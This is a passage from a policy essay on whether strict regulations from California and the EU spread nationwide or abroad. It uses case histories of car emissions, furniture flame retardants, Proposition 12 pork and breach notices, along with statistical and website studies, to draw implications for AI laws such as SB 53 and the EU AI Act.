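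They expected the Act to influence companies outside Europe in some areas but not others. Medical devices were among the most likely products, because manufacturers usually sell one design worldwide and would have to repeat costly safety studies for a second design. Credit scoring and most government uses were unlikely, since those markets were already divided by country. Foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build other products on, were a possible case, depending largely on whether the final law would cover them and whether compliance would require changes to their training.

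Siegmann and Anderljung thought that, of the duties, risk management and documentation had a reasonable chance of spreading. A study for the European Commission had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. These costs are mostly fixed, so a company that has paid them in Europe can use the system elsewhere for little more. Risk management might also have an indirect effect, because if a company found a fault while checking its European product, an American court could later ask why it had not fixed the same fault in its American product. Siegmann and Anderljung recognised that this might instead encourage some companies to keep their products separate, so that a problem found in one would be weaker evidence of a problem in the other.

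They were less confident about a duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Adding a notice is very cheap, but so is showing it only to Europeans, so whether companies show it everywhere depends on whether customers elsewhere would trust them more for it or find the chatbot less useful. California had passed its own law on undisclosed bots in 2018, and some commentators expected it to have a California effect. Four years later, Siegmann and Anderljung could find no published assessment of whether it had.

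Their view of company size differs from Frankenreiter's. They expected a market with a few large companies to favour uniform compliance, partly because such companies can afford the fixed costs and have reputations to protect. A small number of competitors can also all adopt the strict standard, so that none is at a disadvantage. Frankenreiter's prediction about smaller companies is based only on each company's own costs. The two views are compatible, but they lead to opposite predictions for frontier AI, where the companies are few and very large.

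The EU published the final Act in July 2024 with an added chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). This met one of Siegmann and Anderljung's conditions for an effect on foundation models. The rest of their forecast is harder to check because the EU has postponed many of the duties it covered. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 as more cosmetic than real and as mainly buying time. Most duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The EU's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, so companies' conduct there will probably be the first real test of the forecast.

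## Case histories: cars, furniture, pork and data-breach notices

Sofa makers are a better example of companies following California's rule everywhere to save money than General Motors, the example Goldsmith and Wu used. General Motors and its competitors sold different cars in California for many years, and they stopped mainly because federal rules caught up.

### Cars: two versions until the rules converged

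In 1967, California had its own emission limits for cars, and several other states were preparing to follow. Carmakers argued in Congress that the way they built cars required one national standard, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Congress stopped the other states from writing their own limits but let California continue. Carmakers then certified some cars for California and others, known as 49-state cars, for the rest of the country.

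In 1990, California's Air Resources Board adopted the Low-Emission Vehicle programme, which took effect with 1994 models. It limited the average emissions of the cars each manufacturer sold in the state. For passenger cars, the limit on organic gases, which help form smog, fell from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. A manufacturer could sell a mix of cleaner and dirtier models as long as the average complied, but cars sold in other states did not count toward that average.

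The cleaner cars cost less than the industry had feared. The board first estimated an extra $170 per vehicle, while an estimate from the manufacturers' side was $788. The board later put the figure at $120, based on cars already in production. But even at $120, a company selling two million cars a year outside California would have had to spend $240 million a year to give all those customers the Californian version.

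Selling two versions was expensive too. The National Research Council lists duplicated engineering and certification, larger stocks of unsold cars, and the difficulty of getting the right cars to the right dealers. Honda told the Council's committee that distribution was one of its most serious problems, and tried to certify at least some models to both standards. General Motors, the company in Goldsmith and Wu's example, employed full-time staff to make sure that its sales in each state with California's rules met the required average. The committee could not work out whether selling two versions was cheaper than building one clean car, because manufacturers would not disclose their costs.

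Carmakers eventually offered cleaner cars to the whole country, but only when other states threatened to copy California. Federal law lets other states adopt California's car standards, and in October 1991 thirteen northeastern states pledged to do so. Massachusetts, New York and Maine had acted by 1993. That autumn, manufacturers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required in the other 49 states if the northeastern states gave up California's programme. The manufacturers particularly wanted to avoid its zero-emission mandate, which required 2% of large manufacturers' Californian sales to be zero-emission cars in 1998, rising to 10% in 2003.

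The negotiations took more than four years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervised them but could not impose the cleaner standard itself, because Congress had ruled out new federal limits before the 2004 models. Under the final agreement, the cleaner cars reached the Northeast in 1999 and the other states in 2001. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the zero-emission mandate and California's limits for medium-sized trucks. The EPA still expected the deal to reduce pollution in the Northeast more than state-by-state adoption there would have, because it would start sooner and would also cover cars brought in from other regions.

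In 1996 California suspended its zero-emission mandate until 2003. In return, the seven manufacturers the mandate covered agreed to introduce low-emission cars nationwide.

The National Research Council concluded that manufacturers would have had no reason to make the national deal without California's technology and other states' right to adopt its rules. It also took the deal as proof that meeting two standards is a real burden. Both conclusions seem right, but that burden had not led manufacturers to sell the same cars nationwide while California was the only exception. Each additional state that adopted California's rules made it harder to keep the two versions separate and left fewer cars for manufacturers to improve voluntarily.

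The 2001 cars therefore pass the first two tests. Manufacturers sold cleaner cars outside California, and they would not have done so without its law. But the cars fail the third, because the companies had promised to sell them in exchange for relief from other states' laws.

The agreement did not produce a lasting 50-state car. New Californian and federal standards both took effect with the 2004 models. The EPA based its limits partly on technology that California's programme had encouraged, and some people told the committee that the two programmes were now practically equivalent. But the law firm Foley & Lardner said the programmes still differed enough that carmakers needed a separate Californian version.

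The two sets of rules converged with Tier 3, a federal standard that the EPA adopted in 2014 and began to phase in with the 2017 models. The California Air Resources Board says the EPA modelled Tier 3 on the state's 2012 rules. According to the EPA, Tier 3 allowed carmakers to sell the same vehicles in all 50 states. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from a trade association of emission-control manufacturers, says this was possible "for the first time". General Motors, quoted in Mobility Engineering's *EPA Finalizes Tier 3 Program for Lower Vehicle Emissions and Low-Sulfur Gasoline*, praised the agency for "creating one set of emissions standards for our vehicles nationwide", which suggests that the company had not already been following California's standard everywhere.

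By 2019 federal law required much the same of carmakers everywhere as California did, so this result was not a de facto standard. The Stanford publication & the West wrote that California's rules had become one because carmakers did not design vehicles for different standards, which was a fair description of the cars. For greenhouse gases, too, the State Impact Center describes a single standard that the federal government, the industry and California had agreed on. After the first Trump administration abandoned it, several carmakers, including Ford and Honda, committed to California's standards through 2026, according to CBT News.

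The zero-emission mandate shows that a law can spread only in part. The battery cars that California expected in 1990 proved too expensive. The board's estimate of the extra cost per car rose from $1,350 for the batteries to about $20,000 by 2000, and the board repeatedly weakened the requirement. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion on the effort. The National Research Council saw an advantage in letting one state try such a risky rule, since the failure affected only a small part of the national market.

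Maine is a small example of companies going further than the law required. It did not adopt the zero-emission mandate, although the states around it did. Manufacturers still sold Maine buyers some of the very clean cars that the mandate encouraged, apparently because it was simpler to supply the whole region.

### Furniture: a harmful standard that spread

California's fire standard for furniture, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), came closer to being a de facto national standard. From 1975 it required the foam in sofas and chairs to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. There was no federal flammability standard for home sofas.

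Stapleton, Sharma and colleagues (2012), in *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches*, tested foam from sofas across the country. They asked volunteers to cut a small piece from a sofa they had bought new, and to record when and where they bought it and whether it had a TB 117 label. A laboratory at Duke University analysed 102 samples without knowing where they came from. The sofas dated from 1985 to 2010.

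The laboratory found flame retardants above trace levels in 23 of the 24 sofas from California and 59 of the 73 known to have come from other states. Among sofas bought before 2005, those from California seemed more likely to contain the chemicals, although the sample was too small to be sure. Of the 61 sofas bought from 2005 onwards, 57 contained them, with no significant difference between California and elsewhere. The Green Science Policy Institute, whose researchers took part in the study, reports in *Majority of couches in new study contain toxic flame retardants* that 94% of the recent sofas bought outside California contained them.

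The labels are better evidence than these figures that manufacturers were following California's rule. A company might add flame retardants because it fears being sued after a fire, but it has little reason to print California's standard on a sofa unless it is trying to meet it. Sixty-six of the sofas had a TB 117 label. Only 24 came from California, and the state of purchase was not recorded for 5 more. So at least 37 of the labelled sofas came from other states, or about half of all the sofas bought in those states.

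TB 117 therefore does well on the first and third tests, at least for sofas bought after 2005. The second test is harder to apply because the oldest sofa in the study dates from ten years after the rule began, so we can't compare these sofas with ones made before the rule. The volunteers were also not a random sample of American households.

Stapleton and colleagues did not investigate why companies treated sofas for other states. Cost is a plausible reason, since a factory that treats all its foam needs to stock only one kind. Some chemicals could also pass from one batch of foam to the next, because foam makers did not clean their large mixing vats between batches. But cost does not readily explain why about a quarter of the sofas bought before 2005 had no more than traces of flame retardants. The rule was already decades old by then, and it seems to have spread slowly.

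The chemicals were dangerous. The most common one in the study was TDCPP, a suspected carcinogen that scientists found in the 1970s to cause genetic mutations. In 2006, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that a lifetime with TDCPP-treated furniture would cause about 300 cancers per million adults. The Commission considers a risk above one per million worth regulating. Another common flame retardant, PentaBDE, affected thyroid hormones and brain development in animals, and its American manufacturer stopped making it at the start of 2005. Furniture makers turned to substitutes such as TDCPP, and the share of sofas treated with it rose from 24% before 2005 to 52% afterwards.

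In 2011 California added TDCPP to its Proposition 65 list, which meant the state required a cancer warning for a chemical that its own fire standard had encouraged companies to use. People in other states, who had no say in the standard, had been exposed to the chemical too. The mistake would have harmed far fewer people if treated sofas had been limited to California, much as the zero-emission mandate was limited to a few states.

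In 2013, California replaced the open-flame test with a smouldering-cigarette test, which sofas can pass without flame retardants in the foam. The new test became mandatory in 2015. Cooper, Kroeger and colleagues (2016) found signs that the use of flame retardants in foam was declining, and suggested that the changes to TB 117 and Proposition 65 might be the reason. Congress passed a law in December 2020 making the revised test a national standard, and it took effect the following June. Because manufacturers now have to meet the standard nationwide, we can't tell from today's sofas whether they would have done so voluntarily.

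### Pork: a separate supply for California

Proposition 12, which Californians approved in 2018, bans the sale in California of pork from pigs whose mothers had less than 24 square feet of space each. The ban applies wherever the farm is, and the Supreme Court allowed it to stand in 2023. Full enforcement began on 1 January 2024.

Pork from a compliant farm looks the same as any other pork, so by Vogel's reasoning a market has trouble enforcing this kind of production rule. California relies on certification and separate handling to tell the two apart. But the same system also lets packing plants sell compliant pork to California and ordinary pork to everyone else.

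The pork industry seems to have converted roughly as much production as California needed. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found that pork labelled as compliant averaged 5.3% of reported wholesale volume between January 2024 and January 2026, up from 3.4% before enforcement. The share never rose above about 7.2%. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture had expected Californian demand to account for 5% to 6% of national production, according to Pork Business' *No Surprise*. Some of the compliant pork went to Massachusetts, which has a similar law.

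Prices also suggest that most other Americans were not buying compliant pork. Using supermarket scanner data, Lwin and colleagues found that pork became more expensive in California than elsewhere. If all producers had switched, the added cost would have raised prices throughout the country. The table compares the 18 months before July 2023 with the period from January 2024 to January 2026. Prices are relative to the rest of the country excluding Massachusetts.

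| Product | Price difference before | Price difference after | California's share of US purchases before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All covered pork | −0.6% | +14.2% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Bacon | +7.9% | +24.1% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Ham | −31.8% | −18.0% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Loins | −2.0% | +29.8% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Ribs | −5.1% | +16.8% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Shoulders | +0.5% | +16.8% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
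| Sausage (exempt) | +8.6% | +8.6% | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Proposition 12 does not cover sausage, and sausage's relative price did not change. A general rise in California's food prices is therefore unlikely to explain the other increases.

The price gap has lasted longer than some economists expected. The Department of Agriculture's first study found that prices had risen 20% on average and 41% for loins, according to DTN's *California Pork Prices Spike on Prop 12* (2024). UC ANR, the University of California's agriculture division, thought the gap might shrink once more compliant pork became available. Two years later it was probably somewhat smaller, but it was still large.

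Lwin and colleagues also compared costs along the supply chain. Packers paid farmers about $10 more for a compliant pig. After enforcement began, the wholesale premium for compliant pork rose by 24 cents per pound, but the difference between Californian and other retail prices rose by 73 cents. More than half of the extra amount shoppers in California and Massachusetts paid was therefore added after the meat left the packing plant. Separate handling and higher retail margins may each account for some of this, but the data do not show how much. Packers were evidently willing to run two supply chains rather than pay the extra $10 for every pig in the country.

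Sales of labelled pork understate how many farms changed. Lwin and colleagues calculated from the volume of labelled spareribs that packers had processed at least 11.95 million compliant pigs in about two years. Those pigs would yield nearly 2.6 billion pounds at the standard carcass weight of 215 pounds, compared with 765 million pounds sold under the label. Some of the difference is bone, trimmings and exempt products such as sausage, but packers also sold cuts from these pigs without a label, including in other states. For example, a pig's ribs might be sold in California and its ham in Ohio.

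Animal Wellness Action's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign document, puts the share of American pork production without gestation crates at more than 45%. A farm can give up these narrow stalls without providing all the space that Proposition 12 requires, so this figure is not directly comparable to the share that complies with the law. It is also hard to attribute to California, because the document lists nine states besides California and Massachusetts that have ended the use of the crates and describes a national move away from them that began about 25 years ago.

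Pork fails the first test, since most of the industry did not extend California's rule to other states. Even companies that had supported overturning Proposition 12, such as Tyson, now supply California, according to Animal Wellness Action. One would expect this if they could convert only part of their supply. Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress to override the law failed in 2026, so the two supply chains will probably continue for now.

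### Breach notices: pressure from people the law left out

In July 2003, California became the first state to make companies tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. The law covered unencrypted information such as a name together with a Social Security number, and required notice only to California residents.

In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a data broker based in Georgia, sent letters to Californians under this law, telling them that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their personal records. It did not write to people in other states, although most of the victims lived there. News reports about the letters led people elsewhere to ask whether criminals had their records too. Attorneys general from many other states demanded that ChoicePoint notify their residents, and within days it agreed.

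The cost of treating states differently cannot explain this change. ChoicePoint knew where the victims lived, so it could easily send letters only to Californians, and each extra letter cost money and might lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. Cost therefore explains why the company first notified only Californians. It notified victims in other states because of public pressure, since refusing to warn them was hard to defend once people knew that Californians had been warned.

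Under SB 53, a safety incident is less likely to create this kind of pressure, because developers report incidents to the state and not to the people affected. People in other states would therefore not learn of an incident from Californians who had received a letter.

After the protests, ChoicePoint's conduct passed all three tests. It notified people outside California before any other state required it to. Its first decision, to write only to the people the law protected, is good evidence on the second test. Without the law, it probably would not have written to anyone.

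But one company's response to one breach does not show that California's law had become the national standard. For that, we would need to know what other companies did after breaches that attracted less attention. There was little time to observe this, because other states began passing their own notification laws in 2005, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. The ChoicePoint scandal thus helped turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, so we can learn little about California's influence from the letters companies later sent to people outside the state.

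### What these cases can and cannot show

Most cars outside California in 2018 met the state's standard because federal law required it, while most sofas outside California in 2008 met the state's standard because manufacturers had chosen to. A survey of the products would not have shown this difference, but case histories can. They can also show which part of a rule spread and why companies changed their minds.

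Frankenreiter observes that most of the evidence people cite for California effects is anecdotal, but selection bias makes case histories a poor guide to how common these effects are. California passes hundreds of laws a year, and when a company changes its products or paperwork for that state alone, it rarely creates a scandal or a national policy to write about. Proposition 12 is an exception because it raised prices and led to a Supreme Court case.

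Some of the famous successes, such as cars, are also doubtful. A fair estimate of how often California's rules spread would start with a list of rules chosen before anyone knew which had spread, and would also count those that stayed in California.

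## Statistical studies: do strict markets pull others up?

Statistical studies can include both places that followed a strict market's rules and places that didn't. Most compare countries to test whether governments tighten their rules when their companies sell more to strict markets, as Vogel's theory predicts.

### Car exports and emission standards

In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer examined whether developing countries that sold more cars and car parts to strict markets had stricter emission standards at home between 1993 and 2008. Earlier studies had mostly used a country's total trade, which includes goods unrelated to car exhaust and does not show whether the country's customers were in strict or lax markets.

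Perkins and Neumayer scored each developing country's standard from 0 to 4. A country scored 0 if its standard was weaker than Euro 1, the limit that took effect in the European Union in 1992, and 4 if it required Euro 4. Rich export markets could score 5. For each exporting country, they multiplied the value of its car exports to each destination by the destination's score, then added up the results:

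exposure to strict markets = sum over all destinations of (value of exports × destination's score)

Suppose a country sells $2 billion of cars to a market that scores 4 and $1 billion to one that scores 1. Its exposure is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. Another country also exports $3 billion of cars, but only to markets that score 1, so its exposure is 3. A measure of total exports would be the same for both countries. The formula uses the value of exports, not the share that goes to each market, so a country that exports very few cars has low exposure even if all of them go to Germany.

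In a comparison of 112 countries in 2008, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with 90% higher odds of having a standard one level stricter, after adjusting for income and the number of cars on the road. That would raise a 50% chance of having the stricter standard to about 66%. A tougher test followed countries over time to rule out lasting differences between them as the explanation. Higher exposure still predicted a stricter standard the following year.

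Perkins and Neumayer also looked at foreign investment in each country's car industry. A multinational that already makes clean engines may want a law that its local rivals would find harder to meet. The evidence for an effect from investment was much weaker. Countries with more foreign investment had stricter standards in 2008, but the link was no longer significant once they allowed for a country's general openness to trade and investment. They found no link in the test over time, though the investment records had so many gaps that we can conclude little from this.

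The export result is good evidence of trading up, but it does not show why governments acted. Exporters may have lobbied for stricter rules, or governments may have hoped that such rules would help their industry compete abroad. Campaigners may have pointed to the clean cars that local factories were already exporting. A growing modern car industry may also have led separately to more exports and stricter standards.

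The study suggests two reasons why carmakers would not sell their cleanest cars everywhere. Advanced engines need cleaner fuel, which refineries usually supply only when a government requires it. Manufacturers may also use one basic engine in several countries but generally choose the catalytic converter to suit each country's rules, because more effective converters cost more.

### Standards for how companies are run

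Exhaust limits are a favourable case for Vogel's theory because they apply to the product. ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management launched in 1996, applies to how a company is run. Potoski and Prakash (2004) explain in *Regulatory Convergence in Nongovernmental Regimes?* that a certified facility must have a management system and a commitment to improve, but doesn't have to show that its environmental performance has improved.

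Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Their earlier comparison of 59 countries reached a similar conclusion. One likely reason is that large customers began to insist on certification, since they can't tell from a part how the factory that made it manages its pollution. Ford and General Motors, for example, announced that they would require their main suppliers to be certified.

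SB 53 is more like ISO 14001 than like an exhaust limit. The ISO studies also come closer than the car study to measuring de facto compliance, because they count what companies did rather than what legislatures enacted. But no government required ISO 14001, so its spread can't show how far a law reaches. The data are also national totals, so they don't show whether the facilities that exported were the ones that were certified.

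Trade was not the only influence. At the end of 2001, the United States had 1,042 certified facilities and Japan had 5,556, although the American economy was much larger. Potoski and Prakash found that adoption was higher in countries where environmental regulation involved less litigation. An outside audit may uncover violations, and a company that expects to be sued over them has a reason to avoid the audit.

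*Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) applied the same kind of measure to labour rights in 90 developing countries between 1986 and 2002. Countries that exported to places with stronger legal protection for workers' collective rights tended to have stronger labour laws themselves. The association with how workers were treated in practice was weaker. Trade may therefore lead a government to copy a law without much change in what employers do, which is the reverse of a de facto standard.

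### When almost every standard gets stricter

The findings in Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* are harder for the trade account to explain. They recorded every change in 17 environmental standards between 1970 and 2005 in 24 countries (21 in Europe, plus the United States, Mexico and Japan). Of the 918 changes, 865 made a standard stricter, counting any new limit as a tightening. Many of the other 53 were not real relaxations. Sixteen resulted from a new way of testing car exhaust, and others came from eastern European countries that had never enforced their very strict limits and replaced them with realistic ones.

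The table groups their counts by type of standard.

| Type of standard | Number of standards | Changes | Share that were stricter | Changes per standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, such as lead in petrol | 6 | 569 | 97% | 95 |
| Production, such as power station emissions | 8 | 253 | 91% | 32 |
| Little affected by trade, such as recycling targets | 3 | 96 | 90% | 32 |

Trade can't explain why countries kept raising their recycling targets or tightening limits on motorway noise. Something else must have raised those standards, and it may have raised product standards too. Governments did change product standards about three times as often, which fits Vogel's theory. But the EU had set common rules for all six product standards, compared with three of the eight production standards and one of the other three.

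To separate these explanations, Holzinger and Sommerer used a regression to predict how many standards each country would tighten in a year. Neither a country's trade as a share of its economy nor the foreign investment it received had a significant effect, even though countries that trade more should tighten their product standards more often if trade pulls standards up. EU members made about 40% more upward changes than other countries after allowing for factors such as income and energy use. Countries also tightened standards more often when they joined international environmental agreements.

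One measure gave the trade account some support, since countries with fewer legal barriers to trade tightened their standards more often over the whole period. But in *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?*, a German version of the analysis, Holzinger and Sommerer looked at product and production standards separately before and after 1990, and the link was no longer significant. They concluded that international harmonisation had a clear effect but economic competition had none.

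This conclusion may be too strong, for two reasons. First, their measure of trade does not distinguish between trading partners. A country that sells mainly to lax markets counts the same as one that sells mainly to strict markets, although Vogel's theory makes opposite predictions about them. Perkins and Neumayer designed their own measure to avoid this problem. However, they report that earlier studies of trade between pairs of countries, in a similar group of 24, found only ambiguous evidence that it brought environmental policies closer together. Any effect was smaller than that of shared institutions.

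The second is that harmonisation may itself be a response to trade, as it partly was with Europe's car standards. The number of countries with a limit on sulphur in heating oil had already risen from three in 1970 to eight in 1974 before the EU set its own limit in 1975. If trade led to common rules and common rules led to tighter national standards, part of trade's effect could appear in a regression as an effect of the EU. But trade volume had no significant effect even before Holzinger and Sommerer added EU membership to the regression, so this can't be the whole explanation.

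The EU result is also partly automatic, because members have to adopt the EU's limits. According to the German article, 42% of the upward changes were outside the EU or concerned standards that the EU did not regulate, so the general rise went beyond what EU law required.

The case histories are less persuasive because 94% of all changes tighten a standard. We should expect many jurisdictions to tighten theirs in the years after California acts, whether or not California influenced them.

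### Chemicals in the bodies of Californians and other Americans

Proposition 65 allows a test closer to how companies behave. A manufacturer can avoid the warning label by removing a listed chemical from its products. If it does so nationwide, people in Ohio should have less of the chemical in their bodies too.

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern in blood and urine samples from a national health survey that examines about 5,000 people a year in 15 places. The study covered 37 chemicals between 1999 and 2016, 11 of which had samples from before and after California listed them.

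For these 11, Knox and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among Californians with the change among other Americans. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(concentration) = a + b × Listed + c × California + d × (Listed × California) + personal characteristics

Listed is 1 if California had listed the chemical by the time of the sample and 0 otherwise. California is 1 for people who live in the state and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b measures the change outside California, b + d measures the change inside it, and d is the difference between the two.

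After listing, average concentrations of six of the 11 chemicals fell significantly in both groups. The percentages below are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

| Chemical | Change outside California | Change in California |
|---|---|---|
| Bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics and can linings | −39% | −33% |
| BBP, a plastic additive | −39% | −33% |
| DEHP, a plastic additive | −33% | −33% |
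| DnBP, a plastic additive | −33% | −26% |
| Toluene, a solvent | −18% | −18% |
| Chloroform, a by-product of water treatment | −18% | −18% |

The average change in California did not differ significantly from the change elsewhere for any of the 11 chemicals. This does not prove that the changes were equal. Within the margin of error, BPA levels in California could have fallen slightly faster than levels elsewhere, or much more slowly.

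We would see a parallel fall if manufacturers had reformulated their products for the whole country. Manufacturers told members of the research team in earlier interviews that they usually do this when Proposition 65 leads them to change a product. But we would also see a parallel fall if the listing had no effect and something else had reduced exposure everywhere. The more completely companies extend California's rule to other states, the more it also affects the other Americans in the comparison, so difference-in-differences subtracts the effect that spreads and can detect only the part that stays in California.

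There were many other possible causes. Levels also fell for 11 of the 15 chemicals that California had not listed by 2016. The median level of PFOS, a chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, fell by 77% before California listed it in 2017. Knox and colleagues suggest lawsuits, other states' laws and an industry phase-out negotiated with the Environmental Protection Agency as reasons for falls in this group of chemicals. Other states, Congress and foreign governments had also restricted some of the plastic additives. The survey mostly tests for chemicals that have already caused concern, so companies might have been giving them up anyway.

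Substitution is better evidence that the listings mattered. Between the 2013–2014 and 2015–2016 surveys, the median level of BPA fell by 15%, while that of bisphenol S, an unlisted substitute, rose by 20%. Companies trying to avoid a particular listed chemical might produce this pattern, but a general move towards safer products would not obviously do so. However, publicity about BPA could have had the same effect, and its legal status was unsettled, since California listed it in 2013, removed it after a court case and listed it again in 2015.

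The timing is more striking for DiNP, a plastic additive that manufacturers used in place of DEHP. Levels rose while DiNP was unlisted. California listed it in December 2013, and levels then fell by 65% between the same two surveys. The regression still shows an increase after listing because it compares the average for all years before the listing with the average for all years after it, and levels remained high just after the listing. There was only one round of samples after the fall, which is too few to establish that the listing caused it.

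Diesel pollution is an example of a more local effect. California's air regulators cut the state's diesel emissions by 78% between 1990 and 2014, and exhaust stays largely where the vehicles are. In the same survey, Californians had lower levels of several diesel-related chemicals than other Americans. But they also had lower levels of about half of all the chemicals in the study, listed or not, so lower levels alone are weak evidence that a law worked.

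Knox and colleagues conclude that Proposition 65 appears to have reduced some exposures nationwide, but acknowledge that for most chemicals its effect was too weak for the survey to detect. Their evidence of a reduction is strongest for chemicals with an unlisted substitute. Part of the study's funding came from payments in Proposition 65 enforcement cases, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* (2024). This gives the law's supporters some stake in the result, although the data came from a federal survey.

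### From countries to companies in one national market

The studies of national laws measure the copying of laws, so they don't show how often companies follow California's rules in other states. Evidence of trading up may count against de facto compliance, because it suggests that exporters were not already applying the strict standard at home.

National borders also make it easier to sell different versions of a product. Countries often have their own fuel, approval procedures and customs checks, while goods move freely between California and Nevada. Keeping two versions apart should therefore cost more within the United States, so companies are more likely to follow a single standard across states than across countries. The country studies may still overstate how much strict states pull others up, because much of the upward movement in Europe came through common institutions, and Congress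 has not created an equivalent for frontier AI.

An average across 100 countries is also a poor guide to what a handful of AI developers will do. A statistical test of SB 53 would face the same difficulty as the Proposition 65 study, because a published safety framework affects all Americans, which leaves no unaffected group to measure against. Comparing developers the law covers with those it doesn't cover would help, but the covered companies are also the largest and were already under the most pressure to publish frameworks.

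## Measurements of websites: do online companies give everyone the strictest state's protections?

Many scholars expected strict privacy rules to spread online, since people anywhere can visit a website and a company might struggle to tell where each visitor is. Researchers can test this by comparing what the same website offers people in different places. The largest studies concern the EU's privacy law, but the same question applies to California's.

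The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal justification, such as consent, to collect or use personal data. People can ask to see their data, correct it, have it deleted or take a copy to a competitor. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An American company has to follow these rules when it targets people in the EU, but generally not in its dealings with Americans. In 2018, American law let most companies use their customers' data as they liked, as long as they described their practices accurately.

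### What companies promised Americans

Google and Facebook are the usual examples of companies that applied the GDPR everywhere. Each company had shown Europeans and Americans essentially the same privacy policy, and in the spring of 2018 each rewrote its policy for both groups.

Frankenreiter documents different responses from other large services. Amazon used much the same policy on its American, British and German sites until 22 May 2018, when it changed only the European versions. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, published a new policy on its German site but kept its American policy unchanged from August 2016 to January 2020. Pinterest showed Americans its new text, which gave rights such as deletion only to users in Europe. Airbnb at first let all users ask for deletion, then in January 2019 limited this to "certain jurisdictions".

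To find out which response was typical, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and were run by companies based outside the EU. The other 336 were a comparison group, with 277 from Germany and 59 from the United Kingdom, then an EU member. For the American group, he collected the version that Americans saw.

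He then measured how much each policy had changed. A program broke the text into sequences of three words and calculated what share of the sequences in the later version were new. If the later version contained 1,000 sequences and 200 were new, the policy scored 0.2.

Between April and July 2018, 178 of the 357 American sites changed their policies enough that at least 10% of the text was new. Only 20 had changed that much between November 2017 and February 2018, so the GDPR very probably caused most of the difference. But 133 sites added no text, and only 66 changed as much as Google and Facebook, whose July policies were more than 75% new. American policies grew by an average of 17%, compared with 60% for the European group.

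The two groups contained different kinds of websites, which might explain part of this gap. Frankenreiter therefore looked separately at 67 services that ran both an American and a European site. For 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy.

Counting new words cannot show who benefits from them, because a policy can add text that helps only some users. Pinterest's American policy, for example, contained a lot of new text that did not benefit Americans. Frankenreiter therefore used hand-coded scores for the April and October 2018 policies of a random sample of 246 sites. The scores covered nine GDPR requirements, seven about users' rights and two about the legal basis for collecting data. A policy could meet each requirement for everyone, for Europeans only or for nobody. The table shows the results for October 2018.

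| Websites | Whose protection | Average number of requirements met (out of 9) | Sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | Europeans | 6.13 | 73 (76%) |
| 150 American sites | Europeans | 2.98 | 52 (35%) |
| 150 American sites | Americans | 1.23 | 10 (7%) |

The European sites had met an average of only 1.57 requirements in April, so the scores seem to reflect the law's effect. On the American sites, 52 policies promised Europeans most of what the GDPR required, but at most 10 of those promised Americans the same.

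Frankenreiter concludes that most American online services treat Europeans differently from other users. This is true of most of the services that strengthened their policies, but only 58 of the 150 services in the whole sample favoured Europeans. The other 92 treated everyone alike, and at least 82 of them met no more than half of the requirements for anyone. Uniform treatment is therefore poor evidence of a California effect unless everyone gets the strict standard.

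### Why some companies treated everyone alike

Some American sites gave both groups the same stronger protection. If they did so to avoid the cost of running two systems, most of them should be smaller sites or sites with many European visitors.

Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies for at least one group. The share of European visitors made no significant difference to whether a site treated everyone alike. Larger sites were more likely to do so, contrary to the cost argument. In his model, an online shop with 10% European visitors and about 22 million visits a month had a 23.5% chance of adopting a uniform policy, compared with 40.2% at 113 million visits.

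The estimate for a dating site with as many visitors as the smaller shop was 80.6%. Dating and adult sites have no obvious difficulty telling Europeans from Americans, but their users have strong reasons to care about privacy. Frankenreiter therefore suspects that many companies adopted uniform policies to attract customers. The largest companies may also have hoped to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed. Seventy sites are too few to separate these motives, and the figure for dating sites in particular is probably imprecise.

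The finding on company size fits Siegmann and Anderljung's expectation that large companies with reputations to protect would favour uniform compliance. But companies can easily undo such compliance. Airbnb withdrew the right to deletion from some of its users with only a few words.

### Promises and practices

A company may do less than its privacy policy promises. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but Facebook had activated it automatically for many Americans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that break the promises in their policies, and the facial recognition settings were among the alleged violations that led to Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019.

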